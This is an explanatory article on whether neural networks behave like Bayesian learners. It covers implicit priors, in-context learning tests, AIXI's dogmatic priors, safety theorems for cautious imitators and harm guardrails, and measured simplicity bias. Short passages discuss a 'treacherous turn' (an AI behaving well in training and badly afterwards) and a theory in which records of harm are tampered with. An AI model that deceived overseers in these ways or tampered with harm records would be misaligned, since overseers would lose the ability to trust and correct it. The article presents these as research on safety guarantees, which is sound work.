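# Are Neural Networks Approximately Bayesian? Known Priors and Implicit Inductive Biases

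## Priors, inductive biases and the two places where a network learns

In Bayesian statistics, a learner starts with a set of possible explanations for its data and a probability for each, then uses Bayes' rule to update those probabilities as data come in. There are strong theorems about such learners, for example about how quickly their predictions become accurate, but they take the explanations and starting probabilities as given. Neural networks come with no such specification. Engineers choose a network's layout and training data, and an optimization procedure sets its weights. The trained network still tends to generalize in some ways rather than others, though nobody wrote those tendencies down. Do they amount to starting probabilities that a theorem could use?

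### A Bayesian learner with three coins

Here, a hypothesis is anything that assigns a probability to every possible sequence of observations. A learner's *hypothesis class* is the set of hypotheses to which it assigns nonzero probability. The *prior* is the probability of each hypothesis before any data is observed, and the *posterior* is its probability afterwards. The *likelihood* is the probability that a hypothesis assigns to the observed data. Bayes' rule gives the posterior by multiplying each hypothesis's prior by its likelihood, then dividing by the sum of these products so that the posterior probabilities add up to one.

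Suppose a drawer holds three kinds of coin, which land heads with probability 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. Half of the coins are fair, and each biased kind makes up a quarter. Someone takes out a coin at random, flips it twice and gets two heads.

| Heads-probability | Prior | Likelihood of two heads | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.010 | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.42 |
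| 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.64 | 0.160 | 0.54 |

The products sum to 0.295, and dividing each by that total gives the last column. To predict the next flip, the learner averages the three coins' probabilities of heads, weighted by the posterior. This gives 0.03 × 0.2 + 0.42 × 0.5 + 0.54 × 0.8, or about 0.65, up from 0.5 before any flips and 0.59 after the first head. A predictor that averages in this way is a *Bayesian mixture*, and its probabilities for the next observation form the *posterior predictive distribution*.

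Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, defines the mixture as a weighted sum of the probabilities that the hypotheses assign to a whole sequence. Dividing the mixture probability of the extended sequence by that of the sequence so far gives the prediction. Here the mixture probability is 0.1925 for three heads and 0.295 for two, so the predicted probability of a third head is again 0.65.

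Other priors give different predictions from the same two flips. With equal prior weights on the three coins, the next flip has a 0.69 probability of heads. Laplace's rule gives (k + 1)/(n + 2) after k heads in n flips, which is 0.75 here. *Universal time-series forecasting with mixture predictors* (Ryabko, 2020) presents this rule as a mixture over all possible coins with a uniform prior. More flips would shrink these differences, provided that each prior gives the true coin some weight. A coin with heads-probability 0.35 is not in the drawer's class, so no number of flips will raise its probability above zero. *Realizability* is the assumption that the class contains whatever generates the data.

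*On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (2007) interprets a prior, the weights in the mixture, as someone's beliefs. Ryabko doesn't need this interpretation. His results hold for every data source in the class he considers, and he treats the weights simply as positive numbers that sum to one. This view suits neural networks because it allows a network to have a prior without anyone holding the beliefs.

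### Why every learner needs an inductive bias

Seeing two heads is consistent with all three coins, and also with stranger hypotheses, such as a coin that lands heads twice and then tails forever. A learner's *inductive bias* is whatever makes it prefer one such generalization to another. The usual definition, which Gordon and desJardins quote from the computer scientist Tom Mitchell, is any basis for that choice "other than strict consistency with the instances". A prior is an unusually explicit form of inductive bias.

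AISafety.info, a project that writes introductions to AI safety, gives an example without probabilities. Someone records their energy level over a couple of days, joins the points with straight lines, and extends the outermost lines past the data. The curve is good where the points are dense, but outside the data it keeps rising or falling, while real energy levels go up and down. More data will not fix this, because the method cannot continue a rhythm beyond the last recorded point.

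A learner that tries to avoid bias by treating all possible functions as equally likely learns nothing from its data about unseen inputs, even though the data rule out many functions. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates this with bowls of oatmeal. Each bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight kinds of bowl. Each kind is either tasty or not, so there are 2^8 = 256 possible rules for which kinds are tasty. After a taster has tried six kinds, four rules still fit the data. For each untried kind, two of these rules give "tasty" and two give "not tasty". A Bayesian with a uniform prior over the 256 rules therefore predicts 50:50, the same as before tasting anything. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) gives the general result. With n inputs, k labels and m inputs already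 seen, exactly k^(n − m − 1) of the remaining functions assign any particular label to a particular unseen input, so every label is still equally likely.

The "no free lunch" theorems extend this from Bayesians to all learners. As *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) recounts, David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer proved in the 1990s that every learner has the same average accuracy, 50%, on unseen examples over all two-label problems. Wolpert concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent. Sterkenburg and Grünwald think this goes too far, and they seem right. The average gives every possible problem the same weight, which nobody has justified and which amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. Without that weighting, it is still true that any algorithm that takes only data does badly in some situation where another algorithm does well. This weaker result is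 enough to show that every learner needs a bias. In Ryabko's version for sequences, an adversary always picks the outcome the predictor rated less likely, so the predictor never does better than a coin toss.

The simplest inductive bias is a hypothesis class with nothing added, which *Applying statistical learning theory to deep learning* (2023) describes as a "flat" bias that treats some realities as possible and the others as impossible. A prior also specifies how plausible each possibility is. In both cases the user supplies the bias as an input, and Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that many standard methods, which they call model-dependent, should be understood in this way. Bayes' rule works the same with any prior, and one can assess the rule separately from the prior.

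Neural networks don't fit this picture well. A network's architecture defines a class of functions, but for a large network that class is broad enough to include functions that fit the training data perfectly and fail everywhere else. The bias that matters must therefore lie in which functions in the class training tends to find, and the user doesn't specify this as an input. According to *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023), this bias comes from the architecture, the training algorithm and the handling of the training data, and it has to be stronger when there is less data.

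Some safety arguments already depend on the details of neural networks' inductive bias, and they can be no more precise than our description of that bias. AISafety.info cites Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, who argue that networks are unlikely to learn a "treacherous turn" (good behaviour in training, bad behaviour afterwards) by default. They reason that networks favour low-frequency functions, roughly those whose output changes slowly as the input changes, and that a sudden switch in behaviour is high-frequency. A commenter on the piece objected that nobody knows how to tell whether something as abstract as deception is high-frequency.

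### The training process and the trained network

A neural network is a function with very many adjustable numbers, called *weights*. The input, represented as numbers, passes through a series of layers, each of which multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds them up and applies a simple non-linear operation. The *architecture* is the arrangement of the layers. A *loss* measures how badly the network's outputs fit the training data. Networks that predict the next symbol usually use log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gave to the symbol that actually came next. Training starts from random weights. *Stochastic gradient descent* (SGD) then repeatedly takes a small batch of examples, calculates how a slight change in each weight would alter the loss on them, and moves all the weights a little in the direction that lowers it.

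Learning happens in two places here, and the word "prior" means something different in each.

The first learner is the training process, which takes in a training set and returns weights that determine a function. The natural candidate for its prior is the distribution over functions that results from drawing the weights at random, as at initialization. This distribution can be complicated even when the distribution over weights is simple, because a huge number of weight settings may compute one function and very few may compute another. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) completes the Bayesian analogy by letting the loss stand in for the likelihood, since many losses are negative log-likelihoods. If training were perfectly Bayesian, the probability of ending at a given setting of the weights would depend only on the prior and the loss, not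 on the optimizer's path through weight space.

The second learner is the trained network. Its weights no longer change, but its predictions depend on its input. A language model given several examples of a task will often continue the task, which researchers call *in-context learning*. Here the distribution of tasks in the training data acts as the prior. For example, we could train a network to predict the next flip in many sequences, each from a coin taken at random from the drawer. Of the sequences that open with two heads, about 65% continue with a third. Log loss is lowest, on average, when the predicted probability equals that frequency, so a network that reaches the optimum outputs 0.65 after two heads, the same as the mixture, even though we never specified that there were three makes of coin. *TabMosaic* (2026) states more generally that a sequence model trained by maximum likelihood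 on a mixture of tasks approximates, at its optimum, the posterior predictive distribution under that mixture. An actual training run may stop short of that optimum.

Even the second learner can have more than one candidate prior. Suppose a mint makes coins of every possible bias and the training set comes from fifty of them. The network might behave as if those fifty were the only coins, or as if any coin from the mint could turn up. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) calls these the memorizing and the generalizing predictor. Both are Bayesian, but they have different priors and make different predictions for a fifty-first coin. The first learner's inductive bias partly determines which of the two the network comes to resemble.

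The two processes also work at different speeds and by different means, so evidence that one is Bayesian is not evidence about the other. *Meta-learners' learning dynamics are unlike learners'* (2019) separates them in a small recurrent network trained on many regression problems. The outer process changes the weights and needs a lot of data. The inner process changes only the activations, the temporary values the network computes while reading its input, and can learn a new problem from few examples.

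### Two readings of "is it Bayesian?"

For the trained network, the answer to one version of the question is automatically yes. Any fixed rule that reads the symbols so far and returns probabilities for the next one also gives a probability for every finite sequence, which is the product of its successive predictions. These probabilities are consistent with one another, so Ryabko treats predictors and data sources as the same kind of object, a probability distribution over infinite sequences. The conditional probability of a third head after two is the probability of three heads divided by the probability of two, which equals the rule's original prediction. Every such predictor, including a language model with random weights, therefore conditions on its input exactly as probability theory prescribes, relative to its own joint distribution.

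A "sticky" predictor shows how little this means. It gives the first coin flip even odds and afterwards always gives probability 0.6 to a repeat of the last outcome. It predicts heads with the same probability, 0.6, after a thousand heads as after two, so it learns nothing about the coin even though it conditions perfectly. One can even write it as a Bayesian mixture over a class that contains only the sticky predictor, with weight one.

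The substantive question is whether the joint distribution splits into hypotheses and weights that someone can state. For repeated flips of one coin, the criterion is *exchangeability*, which means that any two sequences of the same length with equal numbers of heads have the same probability. Every mixture of coins has this property. The three-coin mixture, for example, gives heads-heads-tails and heads-tails-heads 0.1025 each. The sticky predictor gives them 0.12 and 0.08, so no prior over coins can reproduce it. Conversely, Bruno de Finetti proved that, under mild conditions, any exchangeable distribution is a mixture of hypotheses under which the observations are independent. The class of hypotheses still has to be chosen first, because the sticky predictor is itself a valid hypothesis if the class includes processes in which each flip depends on the one before.

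The claim that in-context learning is Bayesian can be tested and could be false. In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) tested a consequence of exchangeability: a model's prediction should not change, on average, if it first generates more observations and then conditions on them. They found that Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 violated this in some settings, and concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian. The result counts against a mixture of independent-flip hypotheses, but the models could still be using a mixture of hypotheses in which order matters, which would hardly be surprising in models trained on ordinary text.

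Later tests disagree about whether language models go wrong in their priors or in their updating. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (2025) found that the models update on coin flips much as Bayes' rule prescribes but often start from a poorly calibrated prior. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) tested models from several families and release years, without step-by-step reasoning, in two environments where a learner must narrow down a hidden answer, and found that none updated accurately. The models also failed to keep their own probabilities consistent with one another, which a bad prior alone would not explain.

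Low loss also does not show that a network is approximately Bayesian, since a predictor can do well on average and still depart from the Bayesian rule in particular contexts, as *Learning Source Structure* (2026) points out. *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning* (2026) traces this difficulty to the lack of an explicit prior and likelihood. A Bayesian has to specify both, whereas in-context learning produces the predictive distribution directly, and the balance between them depends on training.

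The claim that training is approximately Bayesian also has a trivial reading. Given the functions that repeated training runs find on one training set, anyone can construct a prior after the fact that yields those functions as its posterior. The claim is informative only if the prior is obtained independently of those runs. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020) does this by separately estimating how often SGD arrives at a given function and how probable that function is when the weights are random and conditioned only on fitting the training data.

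## What Bayesian theorems about predictors and agents require

Most guarantees for Bayesian learners start from one inequality. None of the terms in a mixture's weighted sum is negative, so the sum is at least as large as any one of them. Write ξ for the mixture and w for the prior weight of a hypothesis μ. Then, for every sequence x,

ξ(x) ≥ w · μ(x).

A predictor's total log loss on a sequence is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the whole sequence. Taking minus the logarithm of both sides therefore gives

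loss of ξ on x ≤ loss of μ on x + log(1/w).

Sterkenburg calls this an optimality theorem because the mixture does nearly as well as the best hypothesis in its class. Its extra loss stays below a fixed bound, however long the sequence gets. In the drawer of three coins from the previous section, the 0.8 coin has weight 1/4, so the mixture can lose at most log₂ 4 = 2 bits more than someone who predicted with that coin from the start. The difference is 1.12 bits after two heads and 1.97 bits after ten heads.

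The prior affects the error bound only through log(1/w), so even a hypothesis with a prior weight w of one in a million adds at most 20 bits. This logarithmic dependence relies on averaging over hypotheses. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) points out that a learner that predicts with only its most probable hypothesis tends to have error bounds that scale with 1/w instead, which is a million in this example.

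### What depends on the truth being in the class

The loss bound holds for any sequence, whatever its source. Suppose the coin has a heads-probability of 0.35, which matches no coin in the drawer. Over any number of flips, the mixture still loses at most one bit more than the fair-coin hypothesis, because that hypothesis has prior weight 1/2. But the fair-coin hypothesis loses about 0.066 bits per flip compared with predicting with the true probability, or about 66 bits over a thousand flips. The mixture loses roughly the same amount, because its posterior settles on the fair coin and it keeps predicting 0.5.

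Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) note in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* that when the truth is outside the hypothesis class and observations are independent, the posterior typically concentrates on the hypotheses with the smallest KL divergence from the truth. KL divergence is the expected extra log loss from predicting with one distribution when another is true.

Convergence to the true probabilities requires realizability. Suppose that μ generates the data and has prior weight w > 0. At each step, the mixture's expected extra loss is the KL divergence between μ's prediction and its own. These divergences are never negative and their expected sum over all steps is at most log(1/w), so their expected values must shrink towards zero. For example, if the coin is fair and that hypothesis has prior weight 1/2, the mixture's total expected extra loss over endless flips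 is at most one bit. Sterkenburg's consistency theorem gives the stronger result that, with probability one, the mixture's predictions converge to μ's. Any positive w is enough for convergence, and its size affects only the bound on the total expected extra loss.

A learner can converge to the right predictions without identifying the right hypothesis. If the observations are independent and the hypotheses are all distinct, the posterior probability of the truth goes to one. The log odds of the truth against a rival then rise, on average, by the KL divergence between the two with each observation. For a 0.8 coin against a fair one, this is 0.28 bits per flip, so the fair coin's 2:1 advantage in the prior disappears after about four flips. But if two hypotheses make the same predictions about everything the learner observes, the odds between them stay at their prior value. This can greatly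 harm an agent, though not a predictor.

A computable learner cannot avoid the realizability problem by including every computable hypothesis. The class of all computable probability distributions over sequences is countable, so a mixture over it exists, and it converges whenever a computable process generates the data. But no program can compute that mixture, as Sterkenburg explains with an argument that goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam. Given any computable predictor, a short program can act as the adversary from the previous section, always choosing a symbol that the predictor gave probability 0.5 or less. The predictor's loss on this sequence grows without limit, so it cannot be a mixture that gives this sequence any weight. A trained neural network is a computable predictor, so any class we attribute to it leaves out some computable hypothesis.

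### AIXI and the limits of a positive prior weight

An agent's actions affect what it observes, so in Marcus Hutter's framework a hypothesis is an environment, which gives probabilities for observations and rewards conditional on the agent's actions. AIXI, the agent Hutter introduced in 2000, follows a policy that maximizes expected discounted reward under the mixture ξ of these environments. *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) explains that if we knew the true environment, we would choose the policy that is optimal in it, but since we don't, we use the mixture over all of them.

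The formal assumptions are mild. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, there are finitely many actions and observations, and the discount factors have a finite sum. The class of environments includes every computable one, along with some that a program can only approximate from below, and the prior gives each a positive weight. AIXI's predictions then converge, as a passive predictor's do, but only for the actions it takes, and it may never learn what other actions would have led to. Hutter concedes in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* that loss bounds like those for prediction "can hold for no active agent".

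*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows how badly a Bayesian agent can do with a poorly chosen prior. For any computable policy, such as always pressing the left button, the paper defines a "hell" environment that behaves exactly like the original mixture ξ as long as the agent follows the policy, and gives zero reward forever after the first departure. It then builds a new mixture with weight 1/2 on hell and weight ε/2 on ξ. This new mixture still gives positive weight to every environment in the class, including the true one.

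While the agent presses the left button, hell and ξ predict the same observations, so the posterior probability of hell stays at 1/(1 + ε), or about 99% when ε = 0.01. Pressing the right button then has an expected value of at most 0.0099, because there is only about a 1% chance of avoiding hell and the best possible value is 1. Only pressing the right button could show that hell isn't real, but the agent keeps pressing the left button as long as it expects more than 0.01 from doing so. Leike and Hutter call such a prior *dogmatic*.

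The same change of prior has little effect on a passive predictor. The new mixture gives every sequence at least ε/2 times the probability that ξ gave it, so the bound on the predictor's total loss rises by log(2/ε), which is 7.6 bits for ε = 0.01. An agent using the new mixture, however, may behave badly forever. Showing that a network's implicit prior gives the truth some weight would therefore be useful for a theorem about prediction, but would establish little about a network that acts to maximize expected reward.

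A positive result holds for smaller classes of environments. A policy is *self-optimizing* if its average value converges to the best achievable value in every environment of the class. In *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures*, Hutter proved that if some policy is self-optimizing for a class, the Bayes-optimal policy for the mixture is too. The theorem covers ergodic Markov decision processes, where the next state depends only on the current state and action and the agent can always get back to any state. An environment with an inescapable hell is not ergodic, so a prior over this class cannot be dogmatic in this way.

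The class of all computable environments has no self-optimizing policy. In one environment the left door leads to permanent reward and the right door to permanent misery, in another the doors are swapped, and no policy does well in both. Hutter had also proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter showed that every policy is Pareto optimal in this class, so the result doesn't distinguish AIXI from an agent that acts at random.

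They suggest extra exploration or optimism as remedies, which change how the agent acts but not its prior. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), which extends the framework to several agents that learn about each other, still describes the dogmatic prior as a notable way for AIXI to fail. Exploration is also a poor remedy where a single mistake could be disastrous. The agents in the safety theorems below instead act cautiously when plausible hypotheses disagree.

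### How to keep the truth among the plausible hypotheses

To decide which hypotheses to take seriously, the cautious learner in both the imitation and the harm theorems ranks them by posterior probability. It then keeps each one whose probability is at least α times the combined probability of itself and everything ranked above it. With a smaller α, it keeps more hypotheses.

In the drawer example, after two heads, the rule keeps the 0.8 coin and the fair coin when α = 0.1. When α = 0.03, it also keeps the 0.2 coin, because that coin's posterior is 0.034 to three decimal places.

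The rule is safe only if the true hypothesis never drops out. The proof tracks one divided by the posterior probability of the true hypothesis. If the 0.2 coin is the true one, this starts at 4. The first flip is heads with probability 0.2, which raises it to 10, and tails with probability 0.8, which lowers it to 2.5, so its average after the flip is still 4. When the true hypothesis generates the data, the average never rises, whatever the hypotheses and whether or not the observations are independent. Bengio and colleagues compare it to the price of a share that nobody can expect to make money by holding. If the price had more than a 1% chance of ever rising a hundredfold, an investor could expect to profit by buying now and selling at that level. By the same argument, the chance that the posterior probability of the true hypothesis ever falls below δ times its prior weight w is at most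 δ.

If α is less than δw, then with probability at least 1 − δ the truth stays in the set at all times. Choosing such an α requires a lower bound on the prior weight of the truth, and the condition now depends on that weight directly instead of through a logarithm.

### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues use the rule to imitate a demonstrator in an environment that never resets, so mistakes can have permanent consequences. The imitator starts with a prior over a countable class of possible demonstrator policies. Their only assumption about the demonstrator is realizability, meaning that its true policy is in the class. The imitator takes each action with the lowest probability that any policy in the plausible set assigns to it. These minimum probabilities usually sum to less than one, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks the demonstrator to choose.

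Suppose a demonstrator flips a coin from the drawer to choose between two buttons, and has chosen "heads" twice. With α = 0.1, the imitator presses heads with probability 0.5, presses tails with probability 0.2, and asks for help with probability 0.3. With α = 0.03, it also considers the 0.2 coin, so it presses each button with probability 0.2 and asks for help with probability 0.6.

If the true policy is in the set, the imitator never takes an action on its own with higher probability than the demonstrator would. Including the times it asks for help, the total probability of an action is at most 1 + θ times its probability under the demonstrator, where θ is the probability of asking. So if θ shrinks fast enough, events that would be very unlikely under the demonstrator should remain unlikely. The main theorem makes this precise, assuming the environment responds to an action the same way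 whoever chose it.

The guarantee is weak in numerical terms. For a set A of possible actions, Cohen and colleagues prove that the expected sum of θ³ over all time is at most

|A| · α⁻³ · (24/w + 12).

Since α must be below w, this grows at least as fast as 1/w⁴. They also ran a toy example in which the imitator recommends restaurants to three fussy clients, with about half a million possible policies and α = 10⁻¹⁴. The bound there is more than 10⁴², which is too large to be useful in practice. The imitator asked for help 487 times on average, in runs of around 12,000 recommendations, and no client quit in any of 20 runs. The algorithm did far better than the theorem guarantees, but the example was built so that the true policy was in the class.

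Cohen and colleagues name the two requirements that would be hardest to meet in practice. First, the class must contain the truth, which they consider infeasible in many contexts because no computational model matches a real person exactly. Second, someone must estimate the prior weight of the demonstrator's policy to set α, and they have no general advice on how to do this. A partial remedy is to let the demonstrator make every choice at first, then treat the resulting posterior as the prior. This helps if most of the wrong policies make different predictions early on.

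### A bound on the probability of harm

The 2024 theorem by Bengio and colleagues concerns a guardrail that rejects any proposed action by an AI system that is too likely to cause harm. Each hypothesis, which they call a theory, gives a probability of harm for each action. Nobody knows which theory is true, so the guardrail needs an upper bound on the probability of harm under the true theory.

For independent observations, the estimate of harm comes from the theory with the largest product of posterior and probability of harm. Because this product is at least as large as the true theory's, the chosen theory must give harm at least as high a probability as the true theory does once the true theory has the highest posterior. The theorem requires only that the true theory have a nonzero prior, but it gives no bound on how many observations are needed. For example, tails might be harmful, and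 the candidates might be a fair coin and a coin that lands heads with probability 0.2, with equal priors. If the second coin is the true one and the first two flips are heads, the fair coin has the larger product, so the estimated probability of harm is 0.5 when the true probability is 0.8.

For data of any kind, if α < δw, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true probability of harm never exceeds the highest probability that any theory in the plausible set gives. In the coin example, α = 0.03 keeps the 0.2 coin in the set and gives the correct bound of 0.8.

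The mixture's prediction is not a substitute for this. It gives tails a probability of only 0.35 here, and in some cases no amount of data would correct it. Bengio and colleagues compare a theory in which the harm variable means that harm occurred with one in which it means that harm was recorded. The two predict the same observations until somebody tampers with the records, so their odds stay at their prior value, as with the dogmatic prior. A mixture would keep averaging the two, whereas the guardrail uses the more pessimistic one, as long as α is small enough to keep both in the set.

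They tested this in a simulated game with ten possible actions. A hidden list of ten binary digits determines the average rewards, and too large a reward causes an explosion that ends the game. The prior was uniform over the 1,024 possible lists. At very small α, the guardrail rejected almost everything, so there were few explosions but little reward. At α close to one, it rejected very little and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it performed much like a guardrail based on the mixture's prediction alone.

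With a uniform prior, the theorem is informative only if α is below 1/1,024, so even this small game requires a value towards the cautious end of the range. Bengio and colleagues list overcaution as an open problem, because a simple theory may fit any amount of data and still classify harmless actions as harmful. They also list errors in a learned estimate of the posterior. A later section discusses these errors and the use of ensembles as a substitute.

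### A 2026 successor that adds a second prior

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) starts from a predictor that training has moved only part of the way to the Bayesian posterior. The hypotheses are causal models written as programs. The paper assumes that the prior gives each of them positive weight and that at least one is correct. Training pushes the predictor towards the posterior probabilities of statements in natural language, and a guardrail withholds any answer that the predictor estimates would raise the odds of a specified harm too much.

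The safety theorem bounds the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one that would raise the odds of harm above a set limit if deployed behind the guardrail. Bengio and colleagues group predictors with similar training loss into bands. Let R be the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any band at random initialization, and C the largest factor by which training raises that fraction within a band. The bound is C × R, so if R were one in a billion and C were a thousand, the probability would be at most one in a million.

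The proof is a few lines of algebra, and the substantive claim is that C and R are small. The paper argues that R is small because serious harm would take many coordinated errors, and that C is small because training never rewards a predictor for the consequences of its answers, but it measures neither. R will be hard to measure because randomly initialized networks almost never predict well, so sampling them would reveal little about the low-loss bands.

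R depends on the initialization distribution, which Bengio and colleagues explicitly distinguish from the Bayesian prior. The theorem is therefore unusual in directly using the inductive bias of a network's training. A limitation is that it measures danger by the exact posterior, so it doesn't count a hazard that the data and the prior don't reveal.

### Five questions to put to a theorem

Before applying a result of this kind to a neural network, one can ask:

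1. **Must the class be stated?** Proving a loss bound against one hypothesis requires knowing only that hypothesis and its weight. Running the imitator requires a list of policies.
2. **Must the weights be known, or only bounded below for the truth?** A bound is usually enough for prediction. For AIXI, the weights of false hypotheses can decide what the agent does.
3. **Must the truth be in the class?** If so, a network's prior has to cover the real process that generates its data, which is much harder to establish than a preference for simple functions.
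4. **How exact must the posterior be?** Most of these proofs assume exact Bayesian updating.
5. **Does the theorem use only the mixture's predictions, or also the weights of individual hypotheses?** A network's output can at best be the mixture's prediction. It doesn't come with a ranked list of hypotheses, so a plausible set would have to come from somewhere else.

| Result | Class stated? | Weights | Truth in class? | Posterior | What it uses |
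|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss bound | Only the hypothesis used for comparison | Lower bound for that hypothesis | No | Exact | Mixture's predictions |
| Convergence of predictions | No, if it is known to contain the truth | Above zero for the truth | Yes | Exact | Mixture's predictions |
| AIXI | Yes | Above zero for learning about its own actions; all weights can affect behaviour | Yes | Exact | Mixture's predictions, including for actions never taken |
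| Imitator of Cohen and colleagues | Yes | Lower bound for the truth, to set α | Yes | Exact | Individual weights |
| 2024 harm bound of Bengio and colleagues | Yes | Lower bound for the truth, to set α; above zero if data are independent | Yes | Exact | Individual weights and each theory's probability of harm |
| 2026 safety bound of Bengio and colleagues | Yes, to define the target | Above zero for every model, plus a bound on dangerous predictors at initialization | For accuracy, but not for the safety bound | Approximate | The trained predictor's outputs |

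## Measuring which functions an untrained network favours

Many of the theorems in the previous section need a lower bound on the prior probability of the truth. For the training process, the candidate prior is the distribution over functions that random weights produce. With enough computing time, one can estimate this distribution directly for a small network by fixing the architecture, drawing all the weights at random millions of times, and counting how often each function turns up.

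Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, did this for a network with seven binary inputs. Their *parameter-function map* takes each setting of the weights to the function that the network then computes. If θ stands for all the weights and p(θ) for the density from which they are drawn, the prior probability of a function f is

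P(f) = ∫ 1[θ computes f] p(θ) dθ,

where the bracket equals 1 if the network with weights θ computes f, and 0 otherwise. P(f) is therefore the share of weight space that computes f, with each region counted in proportion to its density.

### A single neuron, worked exactly

A threshold neuron with one binary input x outputs 1 if wx + b is positive and 0 otherwise. The term b is the neuron's bias, which is unrelated to inductive bias. Suppose w and b are drawn independently from a standard Gaussian distribution. The neuron outputs 1 on input 0 when b > 0, and on input 1 when w + b > 0.

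We can plot each draw as a point in a plane, with w across and b up. The distribution is the same in every direction, so the probability of landing in a wedge with its tip at the origin is the wedge's angle divided by 360°. Both conditions hold in a wedge of 135°, which has probability 3/8. We can find the probabilities of the other three functions in the same way.

| Function | Output on 0 | Output on 1 | P(f) | Posterior after seeing output 1 on input 0 |
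|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1 | 1 | 1 | 3/8 | 3/4 |
| Negation | 1 | 0 | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| Identity | 0 | 1 | 1/8 | 0 |
| Always 0 | 0 | 0 | 3/8 | 0 |

A uniform prior over the four functions would leave the output on input 1 at 50:50, as with the untried bowls of oatmeal in the first section, but the neuron's prior makes 1 three times as likely as 0. This preference for constant functions arises without anyone choosing it, because b contributes to both outputs and so makes them tend to agree.

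The preference also depends on how widely the weights are spread. If w has a standard deviation of 8 and b still has a standard deviation of 1, each constant function has probability 0.27 and each of the others 0.23, so the distribution is close to uniform.

### Seven binary inputs

We can write a function of seven binary inputs as a string of 128 binary outputs, one for each of the 2^7 combinations of input values. There are 2^128 such strings, or about 3 × 10^38. Valle Pérez and colleagues used a network with two hidden layers of 40 ReLU neurons, which output the weighted sum of their inputs if it is positive and zero otherwise. They checked that the network could express almost all of the functions, then sampled up to 10^10 settings of its weights.

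Some functions came up repeatedly in 10^10 draws. If all functions were equally likely, almost certainly none would have appeared twice. The r-th most common function had a probability of about 1/(89r), a pattern known as Zipf's law, which gives the most common function a probability of about 1%. Drawing the weights from other distributions hardly changed the relationship between rank and probability.

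Valle Pérez and colleagues estimate that the functions' probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude. They got this figure by extrapolating Zipf's law to all 2^128 functions, because 10^10 samples are too few to measure probabilities far below 10^−10.

The *Kolmogorov complexity* K(f) of a function f is the length of the shortest program that produces f on a chosen universal machine. No program can compute it in general, so they mainly used Lempel-Ziv complexity to describe which functions were common. This measure comes from a compression method and counts the new phrases needed to build the 128-bit string, so a repetitive string has low complexity. In a sample of 10^8 draws, all the high-probability functions had low Lempel-Ziv complexity.

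### The exponential bound

This pattern fits a general bound on maps from inputs to outputs:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK̃(f) + b).

K̃(f) is an estimate of the Kolmogorov complexity of f. The constants a and b (not the neuron's b) depend on the network and the estimate but not on f. If a = 1, each extra bit of complexity halves the highest probability a function can have.

The underlying compression argument gives each function f a code word of about log₂(1/P(f)) bits, so that common functions get short ones. Anyone with a description of the network and its weight distribution can in principle work out this code, so that description and the code word together specify f. K(f) therefore cannot be much larger than their combined length. If that description is short, a function with a short code word must be simple.

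When a network has many inputs, its description is short compared with that of a typical function. With seven inputs, though, listing all of a function's outputs takes only 128 bits, and describing the network could easily take as many. The evidence for the bias at this size therefore comes from the sampling experiment, not the general argument.

The bound is also only an upper bound, so it cannot supply the lower bounds that the theorems in the previous section need. It would hold even if every function had probability 2^−128, and it does not guarantee that any particular simple function is common. Valle Pérez and colleagues say that the general argument does not prove that a map is biased.

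A very short program can compute parity, the function that outputs 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1, but parity is complex by another measure. Mingard's Oxford thesis, *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks* (2025), studies a simplified network with discrete weights. Each such network corresponds to a logical formula in disjunctive normal form, an "or" of "and" clauses such as "(A and B) or (C and not D)". Mingard shows that P(f) exponentially favours functions whose shortest formula of this kind is short. Parity is complex by this measure because its shortest formula on seven inputs has 64 clauses, one for each combination with an odd number of ones.

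This result comes closer to a describable prior than the Lempel-Ziv result does, because the network's own structure determines the complexity measure. However, it is about a toy model, and ordinary networks have continuous weights.

### Initial weights can weaken the bias

If a simplicity bias helps networks to generalize, weakening it should make them generalize worse. This is hard to test with ReLU networks because changing the spread of their initial weights barely changes P(f). Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, instead used tanh neurons, whose output levels off at −1 and 1. When the initial weights are large enough, a deep tanh network enters a "chaotic" regime, in which similar inputs can produce very different outputs.

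They took networks with ten layers of 40 neurons, again with seven binary inputs, and varied the spread of the initial weights, σ_w, from 1 to 8. For each setting, they drew 10^8 sets of weights. The bias towards simple functions weakened steadily as σ_w rose. They then trained networks to fit 64 of the 128 inputs perfectly and tested them on the other 64. On simple target functions, networks with σ_w = 8 made many more errors than networks with σ_w = 1. The σ_w = 8 networks usually learned functions more complex than the target, whereas the σ_w = 1 networks usually learned simpler ones. On very complex targets, both did badly.

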